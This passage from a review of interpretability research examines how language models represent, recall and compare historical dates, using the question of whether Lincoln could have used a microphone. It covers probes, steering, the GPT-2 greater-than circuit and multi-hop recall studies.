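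Šekrst and Geld (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, had already seen signs of this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's explanations could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

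The explanations can still be useful despite this criticism. A normal warm start uses sensible descriptions, and the Russian example led to the discovery of a real fault in the training data. But evidence that an explanation is true has to come from independent checks like that one, because the reconstruction score would be almost as high if the explanation were false.

### Which century a book comes from

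In a follow-up, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on historical periods. They gave Qwen3-8B passages from books written between 1700 and 1920 and asked which of three eras each came from. They then asked again, giving it only an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations at a few points in the passage. Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the passage for almost all of the 32 ways they phrased the questions.

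So the activations probably contain information about the period that Qwen does not use when asked. But the verbalizer is also a language model, so it might have inferred some of that information itself. The three eras also cover 220 years, so the result is closer to a rough sense of period than to the dates needed for the Lincoln judgement.

The score rose early in training and then fell, while the reconstructions kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about the period may add little to the reconstruction, so the verbalizer gradually replaces it with information that helps more. The verbalizer did better on period when it also received a summary of the activations at earlier tokens.

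Bazzani and Mossing also reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy, judged by another language model. They applied it only at the end of training because using it throughout made the explanations vague. The reward should make the entities and dates in an explanation more trustworthy when the text mentions them. If the model recalled a date but never wrote it down, the judge cannot check the date or whether the model used it.

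Autoencoders have also been poor at predicting whether a model's answer would change if something were different, and showing that the model used a date would require such a prediction. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues that tested whether methods that read activations could predict if a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than someone who had only the transcript.

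## How models represent dates and historical periods

The Lincoln sentence mentions neither 1865 nor 1877, so a model that compares dates has to supply both itself. Since 2023, researchers have looked for such dates in the activations of open-weight models, many of them small or now several generations old. They have found dates for people, songs and news events, but most are approximate, and each is a single point in time rather than an availability window.

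### Years behind names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested Meta's Llama 2 models on three lists of names and titles. They trained ridge regression probes to predict a date from the activation at the last token of each one:

| | Historical figures | Songs, films and books | *New York Times* headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 37,539 | 31,321 | 28,389 |
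| Period | 1000 BC to AD 2000 | 1950 to 2020 | 2010 to 2020 |
| Date to predict | Death | Release | Publication |
| Fit, 7 billion parameters | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Fit, 13 billion | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Fit, 70 billion | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

The linear probes' fit, measured as the share of variance explained on held-out names, improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks predicted the dates about as well as the linear probes, or worse. Asking for the date before giving the name made almost no difference to the fit, which suggests that the model retrieves a rough date whether or not it is asked for one. Putting ten random tokens in front of the name made the fit clearly worse.

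These scores do not give the error in years, but *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) does for a similar probe on a newer Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The probe's typical error was 7.3 years for release dates between 1950 and 2020. If the dates of Lincoln's death and the microphone each had an independent error of that size, the gap between them would be off by about 10 years. The true gap is 12 years, so the probe would put the two events in the wrong order about one time in eight. Part of the error comes from the probe itself, so the model may represent dates more exactly than the probe can read.

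### What the probe may add

The probes learned from thousands of labelled dates, so the timeline could come partly from that training. Suppose a model has only a separate feature for each century, in no particular order. A probe could give each feature a weight equal to the century's middle year. It would then predict 1850 for Lincoln, and such predictions would fit very well across three thousand years of dates, even though the order of the centuries came from the labels.

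Gurnee and Tegmark raise this objection themselves and test it by leaving a century out of the probe's training data, then testing the probe on people who died in that century. A probe that had only memorized a year for each century would have no weight for the missing one. They scored each person by the share of other people whose predicted dates fell closer to that person's true date than the person's own predicted date did. Random guessing gives 50 percent. In the largest model, the average was 11.5 percent when the century was in the training data and 11.9 percent when it was not. Leaving out a decade of songs, films and books raised the average from 10.5 to 12.2 percent.

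The model therefore seems to place people from a missing century roughly where they belong among the others. Gurnee and Tegmark still call their held-out tests weak evidence, because the model might have features for overlapping periods that don't match centuries or decades. People from the missing century would then share some of those features with people from neighbouring centuries. But enough of these features, like fine-grained stereotypes of eras, would amount to a rough timeline.

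In another test, the researchers trained the probe without one type of work, such as books, and then tested it on that type. The error rose from 15.9 to 27.1 percent in the largest model. The probe still put those works in roughly the right order, so it had probably shifted the whole group earlier or later. This is a bigger problem for the Lincoln sentence, because comparing a person with a device requires a common scale, and a shift of more than 12 years could reverse the conclusion about Lincoln and the microphone. None of the three lists includes inventions, so these results cannot show whether "microphone" and "Lincoln" are on the same scale.

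Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction. In the smallest model, one neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed this activation at different values, the model predicted different decades to complete sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". They take such neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses dates. This neuron may have a narrower role, though, because switching it off on Wikipedia text worsened the model's predictions most on the titles of songs and albums, as in a sentence about a band's "third studio album".

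### Changing Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, made a more direct test of whether a model uses its dates. They asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of a thousand well-known people and looked for directions in its activations that predicted its answers, including the wrong ones. Seven directions together predicted the answers with a fit of 0.91. They then pushed the activations for other people along one direction at a time. For the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, one of these directions gave the following answers:

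| Strength of push | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year the model gave | 1880 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1964 | 1968 | 2012 |

The stated birth years come out in the right order but are unevenly spaced. The strongest push forward adds 110 years, while the strongest push back removes only 22. Across 100 people who were not used to find the directions, the rank correlation between the push and the stated birth year averaged 0.84.

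So the direction affects what the model says when someone asks for a date, but the anachronism question does not ask for one.

### A timeline in GPT-2's dictionaries

Researchers have also found a timeline in sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2, although nobody gave the autoencoders any dates. The researchers took the features that fire on years and found the two directions along which these features differ most. In the plane of those directions, the year features run in order around the centre, like the numbers on a clock. When the researchers placed other features in the same plane, one for Saddam Hussein came before those for Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, and one for Donald Trump came after them.

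More specific features seem to lie further from the centre. Features for single recent years are furthest out, features for groups of years are closer in, and features for people and ideas are near the centre. Earlier years tend to share features. Even for the period since 1950, only the largest dictionaries had more than a few features for single years.

The timeline has some odd errors, such as placing "medieval" at about the same time as "fascism" but much later than "knight". The researchers suggest that how often these words appeared in books over the years may explain this. Later centuries used "medieval" to describe the Middle Ages, so the timeline may partly reflect when people wrote about something rather than when it existed. That would be a serious flaw when dealing with anachronism, since people have kept writing about Lincoln long after his death.

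The researchers labelled only features that they could date themselves, so the plot illustrates the timeline but doesn't measure its accuracy. No single feature in the dictionary matches the timeline, so anyone checking the features one at a time for a label like "historical date" would have missed it.

### Compressed years

On a calendar, the 12 years from 1865 to 1877 are as long as those from 2001 to 2013. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, tested whether models treat them that way. They asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, and compared the ratings with several formulas. In one of these, the distance between two past years i and j is

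distance = |log(2025 − i) − log(2025 − j)|

On a scale that uses the natural logarithm of each year's distance from 2025, 2001 and 2013 are 0.69 apart, while 1865 and 1877 are only 0.08 apart, so the same 12-year gap is about nine times smaller for the earlier pair. People judge many quantities in a similar way, telling small ones apart more finely than large ones, a pattern psychologists call the Weber–Fechner law.

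The formula explained 58 percent of the variation in the ratings of Llama-3.1-70B. The logarithm of the year, without reference to the present, explained 49 percent, and the number of digits that differ explained 44 percent. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 31, 28 and 30 percent, so none of the measures explained much more than the others. The year 1865 differs from 1965 by one digit and from 1877 by two, so a model that relied only on digits would be bad at dating. The researchers chose 2025 in advance instead of fitting it, and some models seemed to distinguish years best around 2010.

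Li and colleagues found some support for this inside the models, where certain neurons respond more strongly to "Year: 1865" than to "Number: 1865". In the larger models, these neurons' average activation is lowest for recent years and rises roughly with the logarithm of the distance from them. But all of this evidence concerns years written as digits, and a model might place Lincoln in time some other way, since his name contains no digits.

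In *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four models a date to treat as the present and asked them to rate how close various events were to it. The ratings fell smoothly with distance in time up to about 50 years, but beyond that some models gave erratic answers.

Dates can still be compared after logarithmic compression, because a logarithm keeps years in order. Subtracting Lincoln's encoded date from the microphone's would still give the right sign, but the difference would be small, so errors in either date could more easily exceed it.

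### Curved years

Years also seem to lie along a curve. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, told models when three people were born, using sentences such as "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope", and asked who was the oldest. For each of several candidate shapes, they calculated how far apart the events would be on that shape, looked for a linear projection of the activations that reproduced those distances, and measured the error on held-out examples. For twentieth-century events, a semicircle fitted best in all five instruction-tuned models, which came from three developers.

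*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) describes models' representations of historical years as a smooth curve. If the years from 1900 to 2000 were evenly spaced along a semicircle of radius 1, 1950 would be 1.41 from each end, but the ends would be only 2 apart. A probe that measured position along the straight line between the ends would get the order of the years right but their spacing wrong. The decade from 1900 to 1910 would look about a sixth as long as the decade from 1950 to 1960.

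If models represent dates along a curve, that could settle part of the argument over whether they store a timeline or a set of periods. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) reused Gurnee and Tegmark's data on songs, films and books, with a probe that looks for any smooth function of the date that can be read linearly, not only the date itself. In Llama 2 7B, these functions included approximate markers for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. A curve can represent both a timeline and separate periods because its points have an order and different stretches of it point in different directions. Modell could also change the release year the model gave by pushing activations along the curve.

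A model can have a clean curve and still make incorrect comparisons. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model in Tiblias and colleagues' study, had the best-fitting semicircle but named the oldest of three people only 18 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. It may often have answered with something other than a name. Across all the study's tasks, models that beat chance tended to do better where the shape was cleaner.

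The shape of the date representation can also change with the question. In prompts that gave people's birthdays, the representations of the days of the year at the end of the prompt formed a ring when the question was who was oldest, but separate clusters when the question was who was born in summer. A date direction found with one question may therefore work badly with another, which is a reason to look for it in prompts that ask about anachronism.

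### Steering a model into the past

The studies so far concern the dates of people, works and events. A model could also represent the period of a text's language separately from the period of its subject. *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides English into four eras: Old (450–1150), Middle (1150–1500), Early Modern (1500–1700) and Modern (since 1700). It divides Chinese similarly, beginning in the twelfth century BC.

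Each era's vector is the difference between a model's activations when it does a fixed set of tasks as someone from that era and its activations when it does the same tasks in a modern voice. A second version mixes in averages from real historical texts. A smooth curve fitted through the eras' vectors then gives a vector for any time in between.

In a two-dimensional plot, samples from the four eras follow one another along a curve in both English and Chinese. The researchers conclude that the two languages share a geometry of time. The curves are weak evidence for this, because a smooth curve can be drawn through any four averages, and any two open curves that do not cross themselves have the same topology.

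Adding the vectors to the activations changes the style of the model's answers. When asked how to live a good life, Qwen2.5-14B normally gives a bland modern answer. With the Early Modern vector, its answer begins "Thou shalt know thyselfe first", and with the Old Chinese vector, it cites the *Book of Rites* on filial piety. Steering towards an era also helps the model predict real texts from that era.

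To test whether steering also changes a model's knowledge, An and colleagues measured what share of the people and things it mentioned came from after the target era. For the basic Qwen model, the share was 26 percent with the curve fitted to both kinds of average. By the paper's definitions, the other 74 percent should come from the target era or earlier, but the reported figure is 61 percent. Some answers probably mentioned nothing that could be dated, so a low rate of anachronisms may be partly due to the model saying less.

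For the other three models, a separate vector for each era worked better than the curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, 19 percent of the items were too late with the simplest vectors, compared with 42 percent with the fitted curve. So the averages may lie on a curve that isn't very useful for steering.

### Taking the style out

A model that has started to write "thou" may avoid railways simply because texts with "thou" seldom mention them. An and colleagues therefore tried to remove style from their vectors. They collected sentences that say the same thing in the language of different periods and found the main directions in which the activations differed. They then subtracted the part of the time vector that lies along those directions:

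v(without style) = v − (projection of v onto the style directions)

In two dimensions, if style lies along (1, 0), removing it from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The researchers then steered the model with the remaining vector and counted anachronisms again.

Removing style from the vector slightly lowered the share of items that were too late in the basic Qwen model, from 19.3 to 16.9 percent. Results varied so much between samples that this small drop is little evidence that the model represents time separately from style. In Gemma, removing style generally led to more anachronisms, and with one version of the vector the rate rose from 21.1 to 31.2 percent. Anachronisms also increased noticeably in Qwen for the Old era, and the researchers conclude that the models' representation of when something happened is closely linked to how people wrote at the time.

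The test cannot fully separate style from period. Subtracting the main style directions leaves any style that lies outside them or that the model stores nonlinearly. It may also remove some information about the period, because the paired sentences used to find those directions differ in period as well as style. That loss could then explain a rise in anachronisms.

Sentences about different periods, all written in the same modern style, would avoid the problem. Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of names come close, since a bare name has little style. The Lincoln sentence is in modern English, so its style gives no clue that it is about 1863. The eras are also much too broad for this sentence, because Lincoln, the microphone and the iPhone all belong to "Modern".

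### From a date to a lifespan

One date each is enough to judge whether Lincoln could have used a microphone, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes happen to predict the two kinds needed, death dates for people and release dates for works. But judging whether two people could have met requires the birth and death dates of both.

Heinzerling and Inui's results suggest that models do not cleanly separate birth years from death years. Pushing an activation along a birth-year direction also shifted the death year that Llama 2 13B gave, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Some link is reasonable, since someone born a century later would also have died later. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, however, pushes affected other properties, such as a city's population, almost as much as the intended one. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the smaller model has a general code for large and small numbers, which it converts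 into a year or a population.

The best evidence on lifespans comes from Bai and colleagues' study, in which models play historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993. The researchers asked these characters about later US presidents. Models often named them, which a faithful impersonation should not be able to do. One model playing Marie Curie said it did not know the 46th president, then asked "her" husband and learned that it was Joe Biden.

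Bai and colleagues then trained probes on the model's activations to tell whether a person was still alive in a given year. Each prompt named a person and a year, such as a request to say something about that person in 1950. The probes did worse the closer the year was to the person's death. A linear probe can subtract one year from another, so the probes should have worked even for close dates if the last token's activations had encoded both the year in the prompt and the year of death exactly.

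But when the researchers asked Llama directly for the death year, it gave the right one about 91 percent of the time. The model may retrieve the exact year only when it has to write it. If so, a judgement about Lincoln and the microphone made without writing the year would have to rely on a less precise date than the one the model can state.

The probes' rank correlation is high over long periods but below 0.3 within five-year windows. Bai and colleagues conclude that models encode time in relative terms, but this is weak evidence, because an ordinary timeline with some noise would produce the same result. With a typical error of 7.3 years, dates spread evenly over five years would show a correlation of only about 0.2, so the low figure is another sign of imprecision.

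Playing a role also shifted the dates. On questions about when presidents served, the probe's typical error in Llama rose from 2.6 to 10.8 years, although the order stayed nearly perfect. A model that judges an anachronism inside a story or a role may be using a timeline shifted by several years.

Other studies have found representations of how long something lasts. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) varied how far ahead a plan looks, from one day to 500 years. In seven models, position along a direction from short-term to long-term followed the logarithm of the time span, with an average fit above 0.9. They also report that the attention heads representing the time span most strongly are almost entirely different from those that matter when the model uses it. Tiblias and colleagues saw a similar compression of durations, but note that it could be an artefact because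 the durations they chose were already spaced logarithmically.

The closest thing to a representation of a time window is a map that Tiblias and colleagues found in the small Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts described workshops with a starting day and a length, from one day to four years, and asked whose workshop would end first. One axis of the map followed the length and the other the starting day. The model still has to combine the two to work out when a workshop ends, and it picked the right person only 30 percent of the time, no better than guessing among three people. The prompts also stated both numbers, whereas a model has to recall them for Lincoln.

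*Prototype Transformer* (2026), which describes an experimental design meant to be easier to interpret, reports a unit that responds to lifespans such as "1632–1723". The unit also responds to single years and phrases like "late 19th century", so it seems to detect that the text gives a date, which would not be enough to distinguish one historical period from another.

People who died in the same year would make a good test of whether a model stores birth years as well as death years. Lincoln and his assassin, John Wilkes Booth, both died in 1865, but Lincoln was born in 1809 and Booth in 1838. James Madison died in 1836, so only Lincoln could have met him. A model that stored only a death year, or a general sense of the Civil War era, could not tell which of the two men could have met Madison.

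## How models recall and compare two dates

A model with rough dates for Lincoln and the microphone can't compare them immediately, because the information about Lincoln is at the token "Lincoln" and the information about the microphone is at "microphone", a few tokens later. Attention has to bring the two together, and later layers have to compute which date comes first. Researchers have studied these operations separately, mostly in small or older models.

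### Recalling a fact

Much of the work on recall goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the correct answer less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one activation to its value from the first run, and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.

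Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward outputs accounted for up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name. They also edited single feed-forward layers to change the facts a model recalled, for example so that it placed the Space Needle in Paris. But later work changed facts by editing other layers too, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model stores a fact.

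Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information further. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they describe three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many facts about the company to the last token of its name.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
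3. In later layers, attention heads at that last token use the relation to extract the matching fact, "Apple", from the name.

To check the first step, they applied the logit lens at the end of each name and measured what share of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share approached half in later layers. Switching off ten early feed-forward layers reduced it by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

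The researchers tested the other steps by blocking attention from the last token of the prompt to earlier words. Blocking attention to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. In 68.2 percent of GPT-2 XL's prompts, the answer was the top token in the attention output of at least one layer. At the name, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting one fact from many.

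Models differ in which components they use to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more in models based on Qwen.

In these prompts, a phrase such as "is owned by" indicates which fact the attention heads should extract. The Lincoln sentence has no such phrase for a date, because "turned on the microphone" does not mention anyone's death. A rough date may still be among the facts that early layers add at "Lincoln", since Gurnee and Tegmark's probes recover dates from names alone. It is unknown whether any attention head then extracts that date when no phrase indicates it.

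### Temporal heads

Some facts hold only for a time. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the parts of a model that handle them, using prompts such as "In 2009, the name of the president of South Korea was". They found a few attention heads that mattered for such prompts but not for unchanging facts, and called them temporal heads. These heads attend strongly to the year and the subject. Switching them off had the following effect on the average probability of the correct answer:

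| Model | Heads switched off | Facts that depend on the year | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

Without these heads, Llama often named a president from the wrong year. But the models kept most of their ability, so other parts must also connect facts with years. Park and colleagues found several "backup" heads that appeared in only some of the circuits.

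The heads also responded, though less strongly, when the prompt replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". "Gettysburg" might stand in for 1863 in a similar way. In another experiment, adding one head's output from other prompts changed the model's answer from "Vladimir Putin" to "Dmitry Medvedev", which was correct for the year in the prompt. These heads help a model retrieve what was true in a given year. Recognizing that a microphone already mentioned in the sentence is anachronistic is a different task, and nobody has tested whether the same heads contribute to it.

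### The greater-than circuit

The best-understood comparison of years comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They gave the smallest GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any sensible continuation is above 32. They measured

probability difference = p(33) + … + p(99) − [p(00) + … + p(32)]

This is 1 if the model always chooses a later year and −1 if it never does. GPT-2 averaged 0.817.

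To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year and fed the resulting activations into one connection at a time. If a connection carries the starting year, this should raise the probability the model gives to end years before 1732. They identified seven of the model's 144 attention heads and its last four feed-forward layers.

The heads attend to "32" and copy it to the end of the sentence. Feed-forward layers 9 and 10 then raise the scores of all years above 32. Layer 11 favours roughly the next fifty years, perhaps because few wars last longer, and layer 8 contributes mainly through its effect on later layers.

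When this circuit received the real starting year and the rest of the model received 1701, the probability difference was still 0.727, but it fell to −0.366 with the two years swapped.

The comparison takes several neurons, because each one always adds the same list of numbers, only more or less strongly. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of 67 to 99 and fires for any starting year up to 66, and another raises the scores of 34 to 66 and fires only for starting years up to 33. A war that starts in 1720 activates both, which raises the scores of every year from 1734 on. A war that starts in 1750 activates only the first, which raises the scores from 1767 on. Hanna and colleagues found that the ten most important neurons in layer 10 combine in this way to make a rough greater-than comparison.

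The circuit also works for prices, as in "ranges from $1732 to $17", but it activates in the wrong places too. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 still assigns higher probability to later years, and it makes the same mistake with dates BC. This kind of error would be serious when detecting anachronisms, which depends on knowing which date belongs to the person and which to the device.

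It is unclear whether the circuit treats years as quantities. The activations that enter the feed-forward layers are ordered by year, as they would be on a timeline. Yet when the researchers removed all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only to 0.647. They conclude that the mechanism is between memorized answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

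Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* re-examined the task with a cross-layer transcoder of about 590,000 features. On the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the most influential features favoured large numbers, as expected. One mainly favoured years after about 60, almost regardless of the starting year. Others were much narrower, with one working only for starting years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11. A feature that favoured even numbers after odd ones also fired on the "and" in "pros and cons".

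The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than like a general comparison. But Goodfire chose the features using a single prompt and suggests that similar ones may exist for other starting years. Averaging over many prompts, as Hanna and colleagues did, might also have given a tidier result.

The prompt supplies the starting year and the century, so this task doesn't require GPT-2 to recall any dates, which is half of the Lincoln problem. GPT-2 also answers with a year rather than a judgment about two dates it already has.

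### Recall in two steps

To judge whether a sentence is anachronistic, a model may have to recall several facts in sequence. In "The sixteenth president turned on the microphone", it has to identify Lincoln before it can recall his dates.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a chain of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model's output changed to "Sacramento". The model also had a shortcut alongside this chain. A model could likewise both compare dates and use a co-occurrence shortcut on the same sentence, in which case changing a date might only weaken its answer.

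A recalled date can also enter a calculation without appearing in the text. In one passage, Claude had to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. The correct year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph contained features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0, and these fed into the features that Claude uses for addition. Replacing the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 with one for adding two 9s changed the prediction to 1998. This confirms that the prediction depends on the addition, but the graph is the only evidence for the role of the founding year. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, so the published examples are favourable cases.

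Models often fail to chain facts together even when they know each one. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They first removed prompts that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as those where "The spouse of Imagine is" also produced "Yoko Ono". To see who an activation represented, they inserted it into another prompt and had the model generate a description.

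In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, "John Lennon" first appeared at the end of "Imagine" around layer 8, and "Yoko Ono" first appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 17. Biran and colleagues suspected that when a model fails, it often identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that could have recalled his wife. So they copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model a second pass through the layers between. Across six models, this corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures. But they tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted it as corrected if any pair worked, so some of the corrections may be due to chance.

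However, according to *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), facts from later steps can become available at the last token before facts from earlier steps, because earlier words in the prompt also guide recall. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the idea that depth is part of the problem. It proposes a looped model, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, and finds that the model can chain facts reliably if the layers represent those facts in the same format.

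*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models trained on a large public collection of text could follow chains of birth years. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which of them each of three other people shared a birth year with, and asked for the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. The largest transformers reached about 50 percent on the prompt alone, but adding 500 tokens of other text removed most of their advantage. These models are small by current standards, so larger ones may do better.

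### Comparing two recalled values

A model can compare two dates without a long chain of steps, because it can look up both at once. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that this makes comparison easier to learn. They trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about 1,000 invented entities, such as their ages, and on statements about which of two entities was younger. They left a tenth of the facts out of every training comparison.

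The model eventually compared these entities correctly too, but only after grokking, a delayed improvement in which a model first memorizes its training examples and learns the general rule much later. One attribute allows 499,500 comparisons between pairs of entities, but a model that has learned the rule needs to store only 1,000 values.

In the trained model, the lower layers recalled each entity's value at that entity's own token, and the upper layers compared the two values, so the comparison used only the copy of the facts in the lower layers. On a chaining task, the same kind of model never learned to use facts that had appeared only on their own, even after two million training steps. The last step of chaining needs a copy of the facts in the upper layers, and nothing in training leads the model to store one there for facts it never has to chain.

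This is the clearest demonstration that a transformer can compare two unwritten values and apply the rule to new pairs. But the values came from a scale of only 20 steps, and the training data had about seven comparisons for every fact, probably far more than ordinary text contains. Correct answers on new pairs also don't prove that a model has this circuit. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a model can grok without reasoning through such a circuit, and that grokking isn't necessary for having one.

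For models trained on ordinary text, the closest result comes from *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024). The researchers asked 5,000 questions that compared two entities, including questions about people's birth and death years. The model had already given the correct value for every entity used, yet it answered only about 75 percent of the birth and death year questions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also found a few directions in the model's activations that encoded the years, and changing the activations along them affected its yes-or-no answers.

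So a model can answer a question using two dates that the question doesn't state. But each question named the property to compare, and both dates were of the same kind. Lincoln's death and the invention of the microphone are different kinds of date, and a model might not put them on a common scale.

Work on lengths and other quantities gives a reason for doubt. Someone comparing 3 kilometres with 500 metres would normally convert both to metres. A model could instead add two separate clues on a logarithmic scale:

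log₁₀(3 ÷ 500) + log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 1) = −2.2 + 3 = 0.8

The total is positive, so 3 kilometres is longer. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that changing a model's separate representations of the difference in numbers and the difference in units affected its answers more than changing its representations of the full quantities. A model might similarly combine several clues about historical period without working out two dates.

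### A possible circuit for the Lincoln sentence

None of these studies traces how a model recognizes an anachronism. The table below shows a possible circuit, based on their findings, for a prompt with the Lincoln sentence followed by "Is this an anachronism?"

| Link | Evidence from other tasks | Still conjecture | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers add a death date at "Lincoln" | Geva and colleagues found facts added at names, and Gurnee and Tegmark read dates from names | That the anachronism judgement uses this date | Shift only the date at "Lincoln" to the 1960s. "Yes" should become "No" |
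| Early layers add an invention date at "microphone" | Probes read release dates from the titles of songs, films and books | That inventions have dates on the same scale as people | Shift only the date at "microphone" to the 1840s. "Yes" should become "No" |
| Attention brings both dates to one token | Heads copy written years in GPT-2 and extract facts that a prompt asks for | That heads fetch dates nobody has asked for | Block attention to "Lincoln", then put back only the date. "Yes" should return |
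| Feed-forward layers compare the dates | Wang and colleagues found this in a small model trained for the task | That models trained on ordinary text do it for a person and a device | Shift both dates by the same number of years. The answer should stay "Yes" |
| Later layers turn the result into an answer | Claude combines "Texas" with "capital" to get "Austin" | That one comparison serves differently worded questions | Copy the result from a possible sentence. "Yes" should become "No" here, and "No" should become "Yes" for "Could this have happened?" |

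Shifting both dates is the most useful of these tests for ruling out era stereotypes. Moving both sixty years later would put Lincoln's death in 1925 and the microphone in 1937, so Lincoln using a microphone would still be an anachronism. A model that only matches an "old" person with a "modern" device might now class both as modern and answer "No". The researcher would need a probe to check how far each date had moved, because models seem to compress earlier years.

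The shifts also need a control. When van Adrichem and colleagues swapped the representation of the current year between prompts, the swap did not work if the replacement came from a phrase without a year, such as "In summary there". For Lincoln, a replacement from a phrase that suggests no period, such as "the speaker", should also fail to give him a new date.

The position of the question matters too. If the question comes after the sentence, the activations at "Lincoln" and "microphone" can't depend on it. The model must either compare the dates before it reaches the question or retrieve them once it does. If the question comes first, attention can use it to extract the dates as the model processes the sentence. A researcher could run the tests with both orders to see whether the comparison happens at a different point in the text.

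This circuit could also fail if the model recalls a date too late in the network. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the attention heads whose weights link subjects to their attributes are mostly in layers 24 to 45. If the model recalled a date at layer 45, only a few layers would remain to compare it with another and choose an answer. The model might then rely on an era stereotype or a co-occurrence shortcut, even though it had recalled both dates.

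### Why writing the dates down helps

When a model writes "Lincoln died in 1865", the year becomes part of its input. Attention can retrieve the year at every later token, starting in the first layer, so the model can use all its layers for the comparison. If the model also writes "The microphone was invented in 1877", it no longer has to both recall the dates and compare them in a single pass. The task is then much closer to what GPT-2's greater-than circuit does.

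Writing also prompts the model for a specific fact. The words "Lincoln died in" name the relation, just as "is owned by" does for Beats Music, so attention heads can extract the exact year. This may be why Llama could usually state exact death years in Bai and colleagues' study, although probes found only approximate ones.

Biran and colleagues expect written reasoning to be far more effective than copying activations back to earlier layers. But unwritten steps still matter when a model reasons in writing. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two steps for each one it writes could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same amount of text.

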